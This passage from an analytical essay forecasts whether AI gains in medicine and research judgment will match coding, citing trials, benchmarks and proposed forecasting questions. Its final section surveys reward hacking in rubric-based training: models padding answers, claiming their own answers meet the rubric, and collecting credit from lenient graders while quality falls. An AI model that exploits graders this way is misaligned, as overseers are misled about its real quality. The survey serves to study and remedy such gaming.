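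The best outcome data come from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya that built a model into its medical records system. The tool, AI Consult, reads what the clinician enters and shows a green, yellow or red light. In an early study of 39,849 visits, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), reviewers of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool.

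In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, which ran on GPT-4o. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. An expert panel found that clinicians with the tool had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. The primary outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Because the direction of the effect changed with adjustment, the trial provides little evidence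 about its size.

One reason for the weak result is that clinicians often ignored the tool. Experts in Agweyu and colleagues' study reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but clinicians fully followed it in only 19.5% of those cases. Treatment failure was also rare, so detecting a true 23% fall in the odds from a rate of 2% would take about 27,000 patients. It would take even more because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results.

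A study in Nigeria comes closer to a controlled comparison of the judges. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, had community health workers write a care plan for each patient and then revise it after feedback from a model. A physician in the clinic examined and treated the same patient, then compared the two plans without knowing which was which. Academic physicians also compared the plans for 59 of the patients, working from the written notes.

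The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the model had helped in 95% of visits. Academic reviewers rated the plans for 59 patients, and by their ratings the share with an error fell by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined the same patients saw a fall of 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Across the 450 patients with complete ratings, the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the model's help lowered that share by about 1 point. With the model's help, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary laboratory tests for malaria but more for anaemia and urinary infections, and they caught no more cases.

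The sample of 59 is small, and Abaluck and colleagues had picked patients whose original plans looked harmful or whose ratings had changed a lot. The 12-point gap between the two sets of judges has a margin of error of about 13 points. A manual review suggested that most of the gap came from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more aggressive treatment. The academic physicians may have known more about the long-term risks, or the clinic physicians may have known which patients would keep taking the pills. Nobody can tell from the ratings which group was right, and that is a serious problem for a forecast about "expert-rated quality."

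Neither trial directly supports the stall view. Each tested one model once, so it measures how useful an AI system was in early 2025, not whether later systems improved.

### Why medicine is a good test, and how it could mislead

If graders work anywhere outside code and mathematics, they should work in medicine. Developers can train on tens of thousands of physician-written criteria, a medical licence identifies the experts, and some of the advice will eventually prove right or wrong. The widening view therefore makes stronger predictions here than in most fields. It predicts that physicians who don't know which model wrote an answer will prefer each new generation of models by about as much as engineers do in coding, and that patients' outcomes will improve some time later. On the stall view, rubric scores should keep rising while physicians' preferences level off, starting with cases that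 have no textbook answer.

However, large parts of medicine are easy to check, since exam questions have answer keys and many diagnoses can be confirmed by a test. In September 2026, a model from the medical search company OpenEvidence got the first perfect score on MedQA, a benchmark of exam-style questions (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). Progress like this raises the average on any broad medical benchmark, so it would look like support for the widening view even if judgment had not improved.

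*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions to medical knowledge. The open-weight models recognised the change 87% to 94% of the time but fully used the new knowledge in only 51% to 68% of their answers, and larger models did not reliably close the gap. Better recall of medical knowledge therefore doesn't guarantee better use of it, though the exact size of the gap is uncertain because an automatic evaluator did the scoring.

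Advice could also improve a lot while patients' outcomes stayed flat, because most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, some don't take their medicine, and a clinic may not stock the right drug. Flat outcomes are therefore weaker evidence for the stall view than they appear.

### Two questions to post

The first question is about physicians' preferences on cases that need judgment under uncertainty. Before any model responds to a case, three physicians read its full record. The case qualifies if at least two of them say that no guideline or test settles what to do next, which excludes cases that can be answered from recall. The judges then see the same full record, because missing context makes physicians disagree for reasons unrelated to the models.

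Since models already outscore physicians on HealthBench Professional, the judges should compare the later model's answer directly with the earlier one's, as the writing question does when models are near the ceiling. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) is a good template. Its evaluators compared pairs of answers to questions from their own specialty, without knowing which AI tools had produced them. The answers appeared in random order and in an identical layout, and each evaluator judged up to 18 questions.

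Physicians' disagreement needs a correction here. In the HealthBench data, the rate of disagreement reached 38.5% for answers that most graders marked down. If physicians split that often on these cases, each of them picks the better answer only about 74% of the time, compared with 82% for GDPval's experts. Suppose the later model is truly better in 80% of cases in both medicine and coding. Physicians would prefer it 64% of the time and engineers 69%, and the relative progress ratio would be 0.73 instead of 1, just under the threshold. Two physicians should therefore judge every case. Their rate of agreement gives *a*, the chance that one judge picks the better answer, and then

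corrected rate = (measured rate − (1 − *a*)) ÷ (2*a* − 1)

The same correction applies to the coding judges. It assumes that one answer really is better, which won't hold for every case.

| Field | Medical judgment under uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the relative progress ratio for medical cases that need judgment be 0.75 or higher, after correction for disagreement among judges? |
| Opening date | 15 January 2027 |
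| Closing date | 31 December 2027 |
| Source | A comparison under the rules above on MedArena, if its operators agree by the opening date, published by 31 March 2028; the coding gain comes from the study that resolves the coding baseline |
| Fallback | Any study under the same rules with at least 780 cases and two physicians per case |
| Voiding | No qualifying study by the deadline, or a coding gain under 0.5 |
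| Widening view | 60%, inferred |
| Stall view | 20%, inferred |

*MedArena* (2026) describes a platform where clinicians already choose between the answers of twelve commercial models, so the study would need new cases but not a new system. It needs 87 physicians, with 18 cases each. The 60% allows for noise in the correction and for the chance that graders improve medicine more slowly than code. A reader who starts with 50% confidence in the widening view would move to 75% after a yes and 33% after a no.

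The second question is whether the largest qualifying trial will show a benefit to patients on the primary outcome its researchers registered in advance. It is limited to one trial because, if twenty trials tested a useless tool, the chance that at least one would find a statistically significant benefit is about 40%. Headlines can also mislead. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the Kenyan trial, whose primary outcome showed no significant difference.

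| Field | Patient or diagnostic outcome |
|---|---|
| Question | In the largest qualifying trial, will the group with the AI model do significantly better (p < 0.05) on the primary outcome? |
| Opening date | 15 January 2027 |
| Closing date | 31 December 2028 |
| Source | The trial's registry entry and published report, public by the closing date. To qualify, a trial must be randomised, registered before its first patient, have at least 1,000 patients and use a model released in 2026 or later. Its primary outcome must be patients' health or a diagnosis that a test or follow-up later confirmed |
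| Fallback | Results in the registry or a preprint, if no journal article has appeared |
| Voiding | No qualifying trial reports by the closing date |
| Widening view | 45%, inferred |
| Stall view | 25%, inferred |

The two probabilities are close together because the result depends heavily on the choice of outcome. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) points out that researchers have to weigh outcomes that are easy to attribute to the model against outcomes that matter more to patients, such as death, but have many other causes. Sample size also favors the outcomes that are easier to attribute. A trial would need roughly 2,900 patients to detect a rise in correct diagnoses from 60% to 65%, about a tenth of the number needed to detect a modest fall in treatment failure. A reader who starts at even odds would move only to 64% after a yes and 42%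 after a no. A trial that compared a group using the earlier model with a group using the later one would be more informative, because it would show whether patients benefit from improvements in the model.

It is quite possible that no trial will report in time. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled their first patient in April 2025, and *Nature Medicine* accepted the paper in June 2026. At that pace, a trial would have to start by about November 2027 to finish by the deadline. If no trial reports by then, the question should be void rather than resolve as no, because a missing trial reflects funding and paperwork more than the quality of the advice. Physicians' ratings should not replace the trial, since in both Kenya and Nigeria the ratings rose without a clear gain in patients' outcomes.

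The question's author can limit the loss by posting an identical question that closes on 31 December 2029 and a third that asks only whether a qualifying trial will report by the end of 2028. The author should also list every qualifying trial in the registries on the opening date and later record which never reported, because sponsors may publish good results sooner than bad ones. While waiting for the trials, researchers could give models old patient records up to the day a physician had to decide, and compare the models' diagnoses with what later tests showed. This would be cheap and could use the newest models, but it would only test the models on their own, and they already did well on their own in the Oxford trial.

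## Research proposals: can models choose and design good research?

A patient's test results may come back within days, but many research proposals are never tested because nobody funds them. This should make a training reward for proposals unusually hard to build.

Writing a proposal means choosing a question worth answering and designing a study that can answer it. Models have made measurable progress on design, because a checklist can cover much of what makes a plan good. There is much less evidence about how well they choose questions, and most of it comes from small tests.

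### Learning to plan from published papers

Published papers describe both a research problem and what the researchers did about it. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) turned thousands of them into training exercises. One language model read each paper and wrote up to three candidate exercises, each with a research goal, a list of 15 features that a valid plan would need, and a reference solution. Another model picked the best candidate and cut its list to ten items. The machine-learning part of the dataset has 6,872 training goals, each from a paper accepted at a leading conference.

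In one exercise, the goal is to design a system that rewrites the documentation of software tools so that language models can use the tools better. About half of the checklist repeats requirements from the goal, such as full automation, and the rest covers things the goal leaves out, such as a rule for when to stop revising.

The model in training, a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, sees only the goal and writes a plan of at most 750 words. A frozen copy of the same model grades the plan with the checklist and the reference solution in front of it. The copy also looks for breaches of seven general guidelines, which cover matters such as overlooked flaws and wasted effort, and an item counts only if the relevant part of the plan breaches none of them:

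reward = (items satisfied ÷ all items) − 1 if the plan breaks the format or length rules

The grader is no more capable than the model it grades, but the checklist makes grading a plan easier than writing one. Plans grew much longer in early runs because a longer plan is more likely to touch on each checklist item, which is why there is a length limit.

For 100 machine-learning goals, 25 people, from graduate students to senior practitioners, compared plans from before training with plans from after it. Three of them judged the plans for each goal, with 45 minutes for each comparison.

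| What the experts compared | Share preferring the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Meeting the goal's requirements | 77% |
| Likely outcome if someone followed the plan to the word | 73% |
| Soundness | 73% |
| Overall usefulness | 70% |
| Clarity about what to do | 44% |
| Feasibility | 36% |

This is some of the best evidence for the widening view in any field, because a model grader with a rubric produced a reward on a hard-to-check task and human experts preferred the result. The last two rows also matter. During training, the frozen copy gave the plans increasingly high marks for economy of cost and effort, while Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model used as an outside check, gave them lower ones. The experts' judgment of feasibility is consistent with Claude's marks.

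The two graders' overall scores also diverged at about step 120 of training. The plans had begun to fill with unnecessary detail, which may have inflated the weaker grader's scores, so the researchers used the model from step 100. They could do this because they had a stronger grader. A company training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to use as a grader, and Goel and colleagues say human experts would have to do the checking.

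The experts agreed with one another surprisingly little. All three preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original model's for 2, close to the 34 and 3 expected if each expert had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model's plan whatever the goal. The overall figure of 70% is fairly reliable, with a margin of error of about 5 points, but the verdict on any single pair of plans is close to a weighted coin toss. Two experts who each have a 70% chance of picking the better plan would agree 58% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval's graders, so disagreement may hide more of a true improvement here than it does in GDPval.

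The study provides limited evidence about frontier models. It compared a small model with its earlier self, not with a researcher, and GPT-5 remained well ahead in the model-graded comparisons. Goel and colleagues suggest that their training may mostly draw out planning ability the model already had. If so, the gains would probably stop after a round or two, and progress could stall even after a real success.

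Rubric scores also partly reflect detail. In a side experiment, a much smaller Qwen model learned to satisfy 29.7% of the checklist items, as graded by Claude, up from 12%. The reference solutions, which summarise the research in accepted papers, satisfied only 24.1%. The small model almost certainly hadn't planned better research than those papers report, and much of the reference solutions' low score came from their vagueness.

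Training transferred somewhat between fields. A model trained only on medical papers scored 15% better than the original model on machine-learning goals, according to a jury of three frontier models. The jury's preferences matched the experts' only loosely (Cohen's kappa was 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so people need to check this result before anyone relies on it.

None of this tests whether a model can choose a research goal, because the goals came from the papers. Goel and colleagues deliberately leave judgments of novelty and value to human researchers.

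### Research questions that already have answers

FrontierScience, a benchmark of physics, chemistry and biology questions, seems to measure the gap between easily checked and hard-to-check science. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (December 2025) introduced it with 100 short-answer olympiad-style questions and 60 research tasks written by scientists who had doctorates or were working towards them. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad questions and 25% on the research tasks.

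The research tasks are far from open-ended. In a sample task, the model has to explain how changing certain nitrogen atoms in a ring-shaped nickel compound affects its properties, and how chemists make the change. The rubric gives a point for saying that the traditional method forms all the bridges of the ring in one step, and another for explaining how the size of a particular ion steers the reaction. Reconstructing and explaining work that chemists have already done is hard, but it doesn't require the model to decide whether the work was worth doing. OpenAI acknowledges that the benchmark doesn't assess how models generate novel hypotheses.

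GPT-5 marks each research answer out of 10, and an answer needs 7 points to count as correct. This pass mark can make progress look more sudden than it is. If answers averaged 5.5 points with a standard deviation of 2.2, about 25% would pass. Raising the average by one point would increase the pass rate to about 41%.

| Model | Olympiad questions | Research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | Under 1% |
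| Grok 4 | 66% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77% | 25% |

The scores for the other models come from The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*. They are all a year old, and several generations of stronger models have come out since.

The gap between 77% on the olympiad questions and 25% on the research tasks doesn't by itself support the stall view, which is about the rate of progress rather than the level. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, the gain in log-odds was 3.2 on the olympiad questions and more than 3.5 on the research tasks, so by this measure research improved at least as fast. The research figure is uncertain because GPT-4o scored so close to zero. If GPT-4o's true rate on research tasks were 3%, the gain would be 2.4, about three quarters of the olympiad gain.

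Recent progress on the research tasks was less impressive. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 tied with GPT-5.2, and that GPT-5.1, released between them, scored only about 19%. OpenAI called this surprising. With 60 tasks, though, a score of 25% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the dip may be noise. GPT-5 may also have favoured its own answers when marking them, as model graders sometimes do.

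A much higher FrontierScience score next year would fit both views. The benchmark could become useful if scientists graded a sample of the research answers without seeing the rubric. Comparing their grades with GPT-5's would show whether scientists accept the answers that GPT-5 passes.

### Designing evaluations and scoring arguments

METR's November update comes closer to testing whether models can choose good research. Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks in which success depends on judgment. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff scored the designs. An evaluation is a small research project, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what is worth measuring.

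Two claims in a Newsroom America article about the result seem to conflict. According to the article, METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

These are most likely two different standards. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, describes the stricter one as whether a design was good enough for METR to use in its own research. "The bar" must be lower than that, since a model can be slightly above it without producing anything METR would adopt. Faisal's summary that no model clears the bar probably conflates the two.

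On this reading, the ratings give the widening view some support, but the count of useful designs is almost no evidence about the trend. The count stays at zero until a design is judged useful, however fast the designs are improving. It also depends on how many designs the staff scored. If they scored 30 and found none useful, the true share of useful ones could still be as high as 10%. The move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is a real change in expert opinion, but nobody can convert those labels into log-odds and compare them with coding.

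In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. The test was probably LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset of expert-rated arguments, because METR (2026) had used it two months earlier to evaluate Opus 5.5 before its release. Epoch AI describes LMCA as 560 texts that take positions in fields such as decision theory, philosophy and AI safety, and 1,461 arguments against them. The right conclusions in these fields are often disputed, but experts can still judge whether an argument is good. A model's score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts'.

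The human baseline for a test like this is easier to beat than it sounds. There are 2,140 expert ratings for 1,461 arguments, so most arguments have only one or two. Suppose that the ratings of any two experts correlate at 0.5. A judge who knew the consensus of the whole profession would then correlate at √0.5, or about 0.71, with a single expert, because that judge would have no quirks of their own. A model could therefore beat the typical expert and still be a flawed judge. In METR's test, the models didn't beat the typical expert.

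This result counts more against the widening view than the failure to design useful evaluations. A grader of research proposals has to tell good arguments from bad ones when no experiment has settled the question, and LMCA tests that skill directly. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog says that models are typically worse at tasks that nobody can verify by experiment or mathematics, and that reducing the risks from advanced AI involves many such tasks.

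METR's results include too few judgment tasks to support a trend. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". But other evidence from this autumn also suggests that judgment lags. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model near METR's bar, says that the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". The agents' failure in Kapoor and Narayanan's study is further evidence of this lag.

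The main evidence on the other side is Anthropic's comparison of next steps in research sessions, but in that comparison one copy of Claude judged another's suggestions. Choosing a next step is also much easier than choosing a project, because the project already determines what counts as progress.

### A panel now or results later

The post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* sets out a common argument for why research judgment will be the last skill AI learns. Feedback on research taste takes a very long time, and even peer reviewers often can't tell how much an idea will matter, which only time and real-world impact can show. On this argument, model graders, human preferences and simulated research can't substitute for that feedback, however clever the method, because they all replace the true reward with somebody's opinion.

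Human researchers are a partial counterexample to this argument. They acquire taste, though few see more than a handful of their own projects through to a clear verdict before they develop it. They learn a lot from advisers who criticise plans before anyone carries them out, and Goel and colleagues tried to copy this arrangement.

A more careful version separates the parts of research taste that get quick feedback from those that don't. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) does this in a model of AI progress built with Claude Fable 5.2. One part is judging whether a gain in a small experiment will hold up at full scale. This can be trained because a company can run the large version and find out. The other part is judging whether the metric reflects what the researchers want, such as an innovative or widely useful model. Researchers can discover that only through real-world use, and a system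 can game the metric in the meantime.

In ronbodkin's model, the first part improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, and the part without quick feedback improves by half a standard deviation. The model then forecasts AI that outperforms the top human experts in February 2029. If both parts improve at the faster rate, the date moves twenty months earlier, to June 2027. The slower rate is an assumption that better data could replace.

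A panel's opinion is still useful if it predicts results, and how well it does so can be put in numbers. Suppose that panel scores and later results both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of *r* between them. For two proposals picked at random,

chance that the panel's favourite turns out better = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

The panel picks the better proposal 67% of the time with a correlation of 0.5, 60% with a correlation of 0.3, and 50% with a correlation of 0.

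The correlation may also fall once models write the proposals. Panels have learned that human applicants who write thorough, specific plans tend to know what they are doing, but a model can write a thorough plan whether or not the idea is good. The experts in Goel and colleagues' study thought the trained model's plans would lead to better outcomes if followed exactly, but also that they were less feasible. Researchers with deadlines are unlikely to follow an infeasible plan exactly, so they may not get those better outcomes.

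The two judgments have already differed in medicine. In the Kenyan trial, the panel's marks improved, but there was no clear gain for patients.

Researchers can check a panel by giving it old proposals whose results are known. If 50 pairs of these are mixed in with the new ones and four reviewers judge each pair, the panel's success rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. That would distinguish a panel that is right 67% of the time from one that is guessing, but a panel that is right 60% of the time would be a borderline case. The check works only if the reviewers don't recognise the old projects. Since only funded proposals have results, it also can't measure how well the panel judges ideas that an earlier panel turned down.

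Machine learning proposals can be tested more quickly. Agents can now do most of the engineering, so a study can have them carry out two competing proposals and then compare the results. At six days and $3,000 a project, roughly the scale of Kapoor and Narayanan's study, carrying out both proposals in 100 pairs would cost $600,000. That is expensive for a forecasting question but cheap given how important the answer is to AI companies and their regulators. The method favours ideas that agents can execute, and six days of results give only an early indication of whether an idea will matter in five years.

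### Two questions to post

For the first question, a panel compares two-page research outlines by people and by a model, without knowing which are which. Many funders ask applicants for such an outline before inviting a full proposal, and outlines suit this comparison because they are short and rest mainly on the idea. The human entries should be a random sample of real, recent applications, used with the applicants' permission. Real applicants put in effort because they are trying to win money, and a model can't have read an unpublished application in training. The study removes names, track records and any unpublished results. The model gets the same call for proposals, the same page limit and access to the literature.

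No person may choose which of the model's proposals goes to the panel, because the question is meant to test the model's own judgment. The model can write as many drafts as it likes, as long as it chooses which one to submit.

| Field | Outline research proposals |
|---|---|
| Question | Will an experienced review panel rank the model's proposal above the researcher's in at least 50% of blind comparisons? |
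| Opening date | 15 January 2027 |
| Closing date | 31 December 2027 |
| Source | A study independent of AI developers, with at least 100 pairs of outlines and four reviewers per pair, published by 31 March 2028. Each reviewer must have served on at least two earlier funding panels in the field |
| Fallback | Any study under the same rules with at least 190 independent blind comparisons |
| Voiding | No qualifying study by the deadline, or people selected among the model's proposals |
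| Widening view | 65%, inferred |
| Stall view | 25%, inferred |

Reviewers must rank the two proposals without ties, so a rate of 50% means exact parity. Parity is also a convenient threshold when judges disagree as much as Goel and colleagues' experts did, because on average their disagreement can't move a rate from one side of 50% to the other. The reviewing would take 300 hours at 45 minutes per comparison, and the margin of error would be about 7 points.

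The probability of a yes is as high as 25% under the stall view because thoroughness alone might impress the panel. It is only 65% under the widening view because METR's staff have yet to see a model produce an evaluation they would use, and a year is a short time. For someone who starts at even odds, a yes raises confidence in the widening view to 72%, and a no lowers it to 32%. If the study also includes proposals by the best model from the opening date, the relative progress ratio takes little extra work to calculate.

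The other question concerns OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI could announce that it has met the target, but it would then be deciding for itself what counts as an automated researcher. The "research intern" it announced in September works on what others assign. The obvious requirement for a researcher is the ability to decide what to work on, and OpenAI itself wrote in its account of FrontierScience that scientists still rely on human judgment to frame problems.

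For this question, OpenAI's system and an experienced researcher each choose a research direction in machine learning, given the same brief and budget. An agent from a different developer carries out both projects so that neither side works with a familiar partner, and the researcher knows in advance that an agent will do the work. Reviewers then read both sets of results without knowing who chose which direction, and say which project taught them more.

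| Field | OpenAI's automated researcher |
|---|---|
| Question | Will reviewers prefer the results of the direction that OpenAI's system chose in at least 50% of blind comparisons with a researcher's? |
| Opening date | 15 January 2027 |
| Closing date | 31 March 2028 |
| Source | A study independent of OpenAI, with at least 100 pairs of completed projects and four reviewers per pair, published by 30 September 2028. It tests the strongest OpenAI system that outsiders can use by the closing date |
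| Fallback | Any study under the same rules with at least 190 independent blind comparisons |
| Voiding | No qualifying study by the deadline |
| Widening view | 40%, inferred |
| Stall view | 10%, inferred |

OpenAI may well not release such a system at first. As an exception to the usual rule, an unreleased system counts here if outside researchers run the test themselves. Such a test is practical because choosing 100 directions should take a system far less time than carrying them out. METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5 before its release, which would probably be enough. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of that evaluation before METR approved the final text. A study that resolves this question should not give OpenAI the same right.

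A yes would raise a reader who starts at even odds to 80% confidence in the widening view. A no would lower that reader only to 40%, because even people who expect graders to keep improving could think March 2028 is too early. The two questions are more informative together. If panels prefer the models' proposals but reviewers don't prefer the results, models will have learned to write what panels like faster than they have learned to choose good research, and a developer who trains on panels' opinions will be rewarding the wrong skill.

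## Graders under training pressure: does the rubric score still mean quality?

Better memos, medical advice and proposals could all come from skills transferred from training on code and mathematics, but a controlled experiment could show whether the grader was responsible. Researchers would train one copy of a model on rubric rewards in a hard-to-check field, train a second for just as long on code and mathematics, and leave a third alone. Experts would then compare the copies' work without knowing which copy produced it. If they preferred the first copy's work to the second's, the grader would be responsible for the difference. If both copies improved equally over the third, transfer alone could explain the gain.

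The closest experiments, from 2026, mostly compare the first copy with the third and use other models as judges. The two copies differ only in the rubric training, so this comparison can rule out transfer from code, but it doesn't show whether the judges are right.

### The reward and the gap

Many rubrics list faults as well as merits. In the reward that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out, avoiding a fault earns points just as including a merit does:

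reward = (weight of merits present + weight of faults avoided) ÷ total weight of merits and faults

Suppose the rubric for the contract-dispute memo, which scored 9 out of 12, also gives 4 points for inventing no case citations. The memo would then score 13 out of 16 (0.81) if its citations are real and 9 out of 16 (0.56) if one isn't. An empty page would score 5 out of 16, with 1 point for being under two pages long and 4 for inventing no citations.

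The training grader has to be cheap because it marks every attempt. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a model make 16 attempts at each prompt and used GPT-4o-mini to mark them. They trusted Claude Sonnet 4.6 more, but it costs 20 times as much, so they used it only once every 20 training steps, on a separate set of test questions that both graders marked. The proxy–gold gap is the difference between the training grader's score (the proxy) and the stronger grader's score (the gold) on those questions.

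A wide gap between the training grader's scores and a stronger grader's proves little by itself, because the stronger grader may just be stricter. But if it were stricter by a constant amount, the two sets of scores would rise and fall together. That kind of strictness can't explain the stronger grader's scores falling while the training grader's rise.

### The two scores rise together, then separate

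Yang and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the 1,000 conversations in HealthBench Hard, with Claude and GPT-4o-mini as graders. The scores from both graders rose for about 240 training steps. Claude's scores then peaked at 31.2% and started to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%, and the gap between them grew from 29 points to 44. On science questions, the scores Claude gave fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46%.

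Mahmoud and colleagues got similar results with Qwen2.5, an older open model, and then changed the grader. They trained one copy with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another with GPT-OSS-120B, a much stronger open model. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met and measured the share that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all marked as unmet. With GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Under GPT-4o-mini, the share rose about as fast for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models as for the 7-billion one.

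The better grader also led to a better model. On HealthBench, the copy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and later lost a quarter of its gain. The copy trained with the better grader improved until about step 350 and held its score. Its final gain was about 40% larger than the first copy's peak gain. This supports the widening view, which depends on better graders moving the peak later and higher.

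Such different results would have been hard to predict from a conventional accuracy check. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 on macro-F1 against medical experts' labels, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2. The answers in that check came from models that had not trained against either grader, so they contained none of the tricks that models learn from such training. An agreement rate like the 66% for GDPval's automatic grader is therefore weak evidence of how reliable the grader would be as a training reward.

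### Credit for things the answer doesn't contain

Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort 53,447 cases of undeserved credit by cause. The cases were split roughly equally among three causes. The grader gave credit when the answer met only part of a criterion, inferred something the answer never stated, or accepted a remark that was merely on the right topic. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many mistakes as GPT-4o-mini, but the three causes accounted for nearly the same proportions of them.

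*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested whether graders still give credit when an answer no longer meets the criterion. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training, removing whatever satisfied the criterion, and the grader then marked them again. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit 82% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4 mini did so 70% of the time. Some deletions may have been incomplete, but probably not most of them. In one of the paper's examples, a patient who has had a stent fitted asks how often to come back for checkups and whether that depends on the region. One point requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, and the grader gives it the point.

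A model can also learn to praise its own answers. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly claimed that its answers met the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the prompt had asked for. By step 600, all eight of its answers got full marks on 41% of prompts. This kind of training compares a model's answers to the same prompt, so the rubric scores gave the model nothing to learn from on those prompts.

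### Qualities the checklist leaves out

Even a perfect grader can score only what the rubric covers. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical model that had trained with the stronger grader. With the rubric, the three frontier judges preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts, but without it they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78%. Training raised completeness by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale but lowered conciseness by 2.9, relevance by 1.1 and factual correctness by 0.9. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics was for including something, and only 9% was for being correct or leaving something out.

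In the same study, replacing GPT-4o-mini with the stronger grader cut the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. By this rough estimate, GPT-4o-mini's mistakes caused at least 58% of the loss in medicine and about 80% in science. Omissions from the rubric account for at most the rest, because the stronger grader still makes some mistakes.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) blames the weighted sum rather than the criteria. Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical rubrics raised its score on HealthBench's case-by-case criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Told "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to see a doctor should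 not be buried in text.

In a weighted sum, an easy criterion can add as many points as a hard one, so a model can make up for a missing decision by collecting easy points. The researchers checked this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about the same change as a harmless paraphrase caused. They then grouped the same criteria, word for word, so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it. After training on this reward, the model scored 34.9 on the physicians' criteria instead of 26.0. Shortening the answers by 42% raised the score only to 27.1.

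These explanations are compatible. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that a chat model's total rubric score kept rising while its score on criteria about conciseness fell steadily. The rubrics included conciseness but gave it too little weight to matter. Some criteria are also bad measures of quality, even when graded accurately. One rubric in Yang and colleagues' training data, for a question about the typical age for a childhood elbow injury, requires the answer to use each of two synonyms for the injury at least twice.

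Rubrics seem to work better when a model is under less pressure to exploit them. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one copy of the model learned by imitating example answers, each of which had the highest rubric score among six candidates. Its score on the physicians' criteria rose to 66.3. Part of that gain may have come from whatever produced the examples, but the same approach to grading that picked good answers was harmful when used as a reward.

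### How much the remedies recover

| Change to the training | Test | Ordinary rubric training | With the change | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore a random half of the criteria at each step (Yang and colleagues) | HealthBench Hard | 28.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 at the ordinary run's peak |
| The same | ResearchQA (science) | 50.4 | 57.4 | 67.5 at the ordinary run's peak |
| Require every criterion in a group, and add conditions that void the group (*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*) | Physicians' agreed criteria | 26.0 | 36.8 | 54.1 before training |
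| Give credit only for content the answer contains and supports (Fan and Yoon) | Accuracy on HealthBench Hard | 7.2 | 10.3 | 9.7 with a different training algorithm |
| Count each aspect of quality equally (Xia and colleagues) | Arena-Hard (chat) | 67.4 | 72.5 | 77.1 with a reward model of overall preference |

Every change helps, but most look weak against the comparisons in the last column. Yang and colleagues' method slows the decline after the peak but barely raises the peak. A developer who stopped ordinary training at the right step would do better than one who used the method and trained on to step 600. The method also leaves most of the proxy–gold gap. Late in medical training, the gap averaged 40 points without the method and 38 with it. In science, the averages were 37 and 30.

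Fan and Yoon's gain looks large compared with the ordinary algorithm but small compared with a different one. They trained each configuration only once, so the 0.6 difference could be chance.

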